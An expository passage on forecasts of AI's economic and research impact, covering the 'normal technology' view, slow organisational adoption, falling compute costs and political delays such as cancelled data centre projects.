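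In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view. They agree that AI will be transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They take the prospect of automated AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues cite earlier work by Narayanan and Kapoor for the possibility that even human-level AI will be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and slow enough for societies to adapt.

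Organisations would also have to change, which is a strong reason not to treat the arrival date of an automated coder as the date of an economic transformation. A hospital that buys a better AI system still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that institutions already take years to respond to new technology and may not speed up when AI research does. They add that rapid progress could draw more attention from policymakers and lead to reforms.

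Slow adoption is a weaker argument against a fast research loop. The loop needs only a few AI companies to change how they work, and they have adopted their own tools very quickly. Slow adoption elsewhere would reduce the revenue that pays for more computing power, but investors could make up some of the difference for a while. Some effects also need very little adoption. For example, a small group with a capable system could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own.

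Even if the best models stopped improving, costs could also fall enough for today's abilities to spread widely. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This forecast extrapolates a trend and doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration, but it does not predict how quickly organisations would adopt the cheaper AI.

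Politics could delay both AI capabilities and their effects. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The AI Futures forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the slowdown caused the delay.
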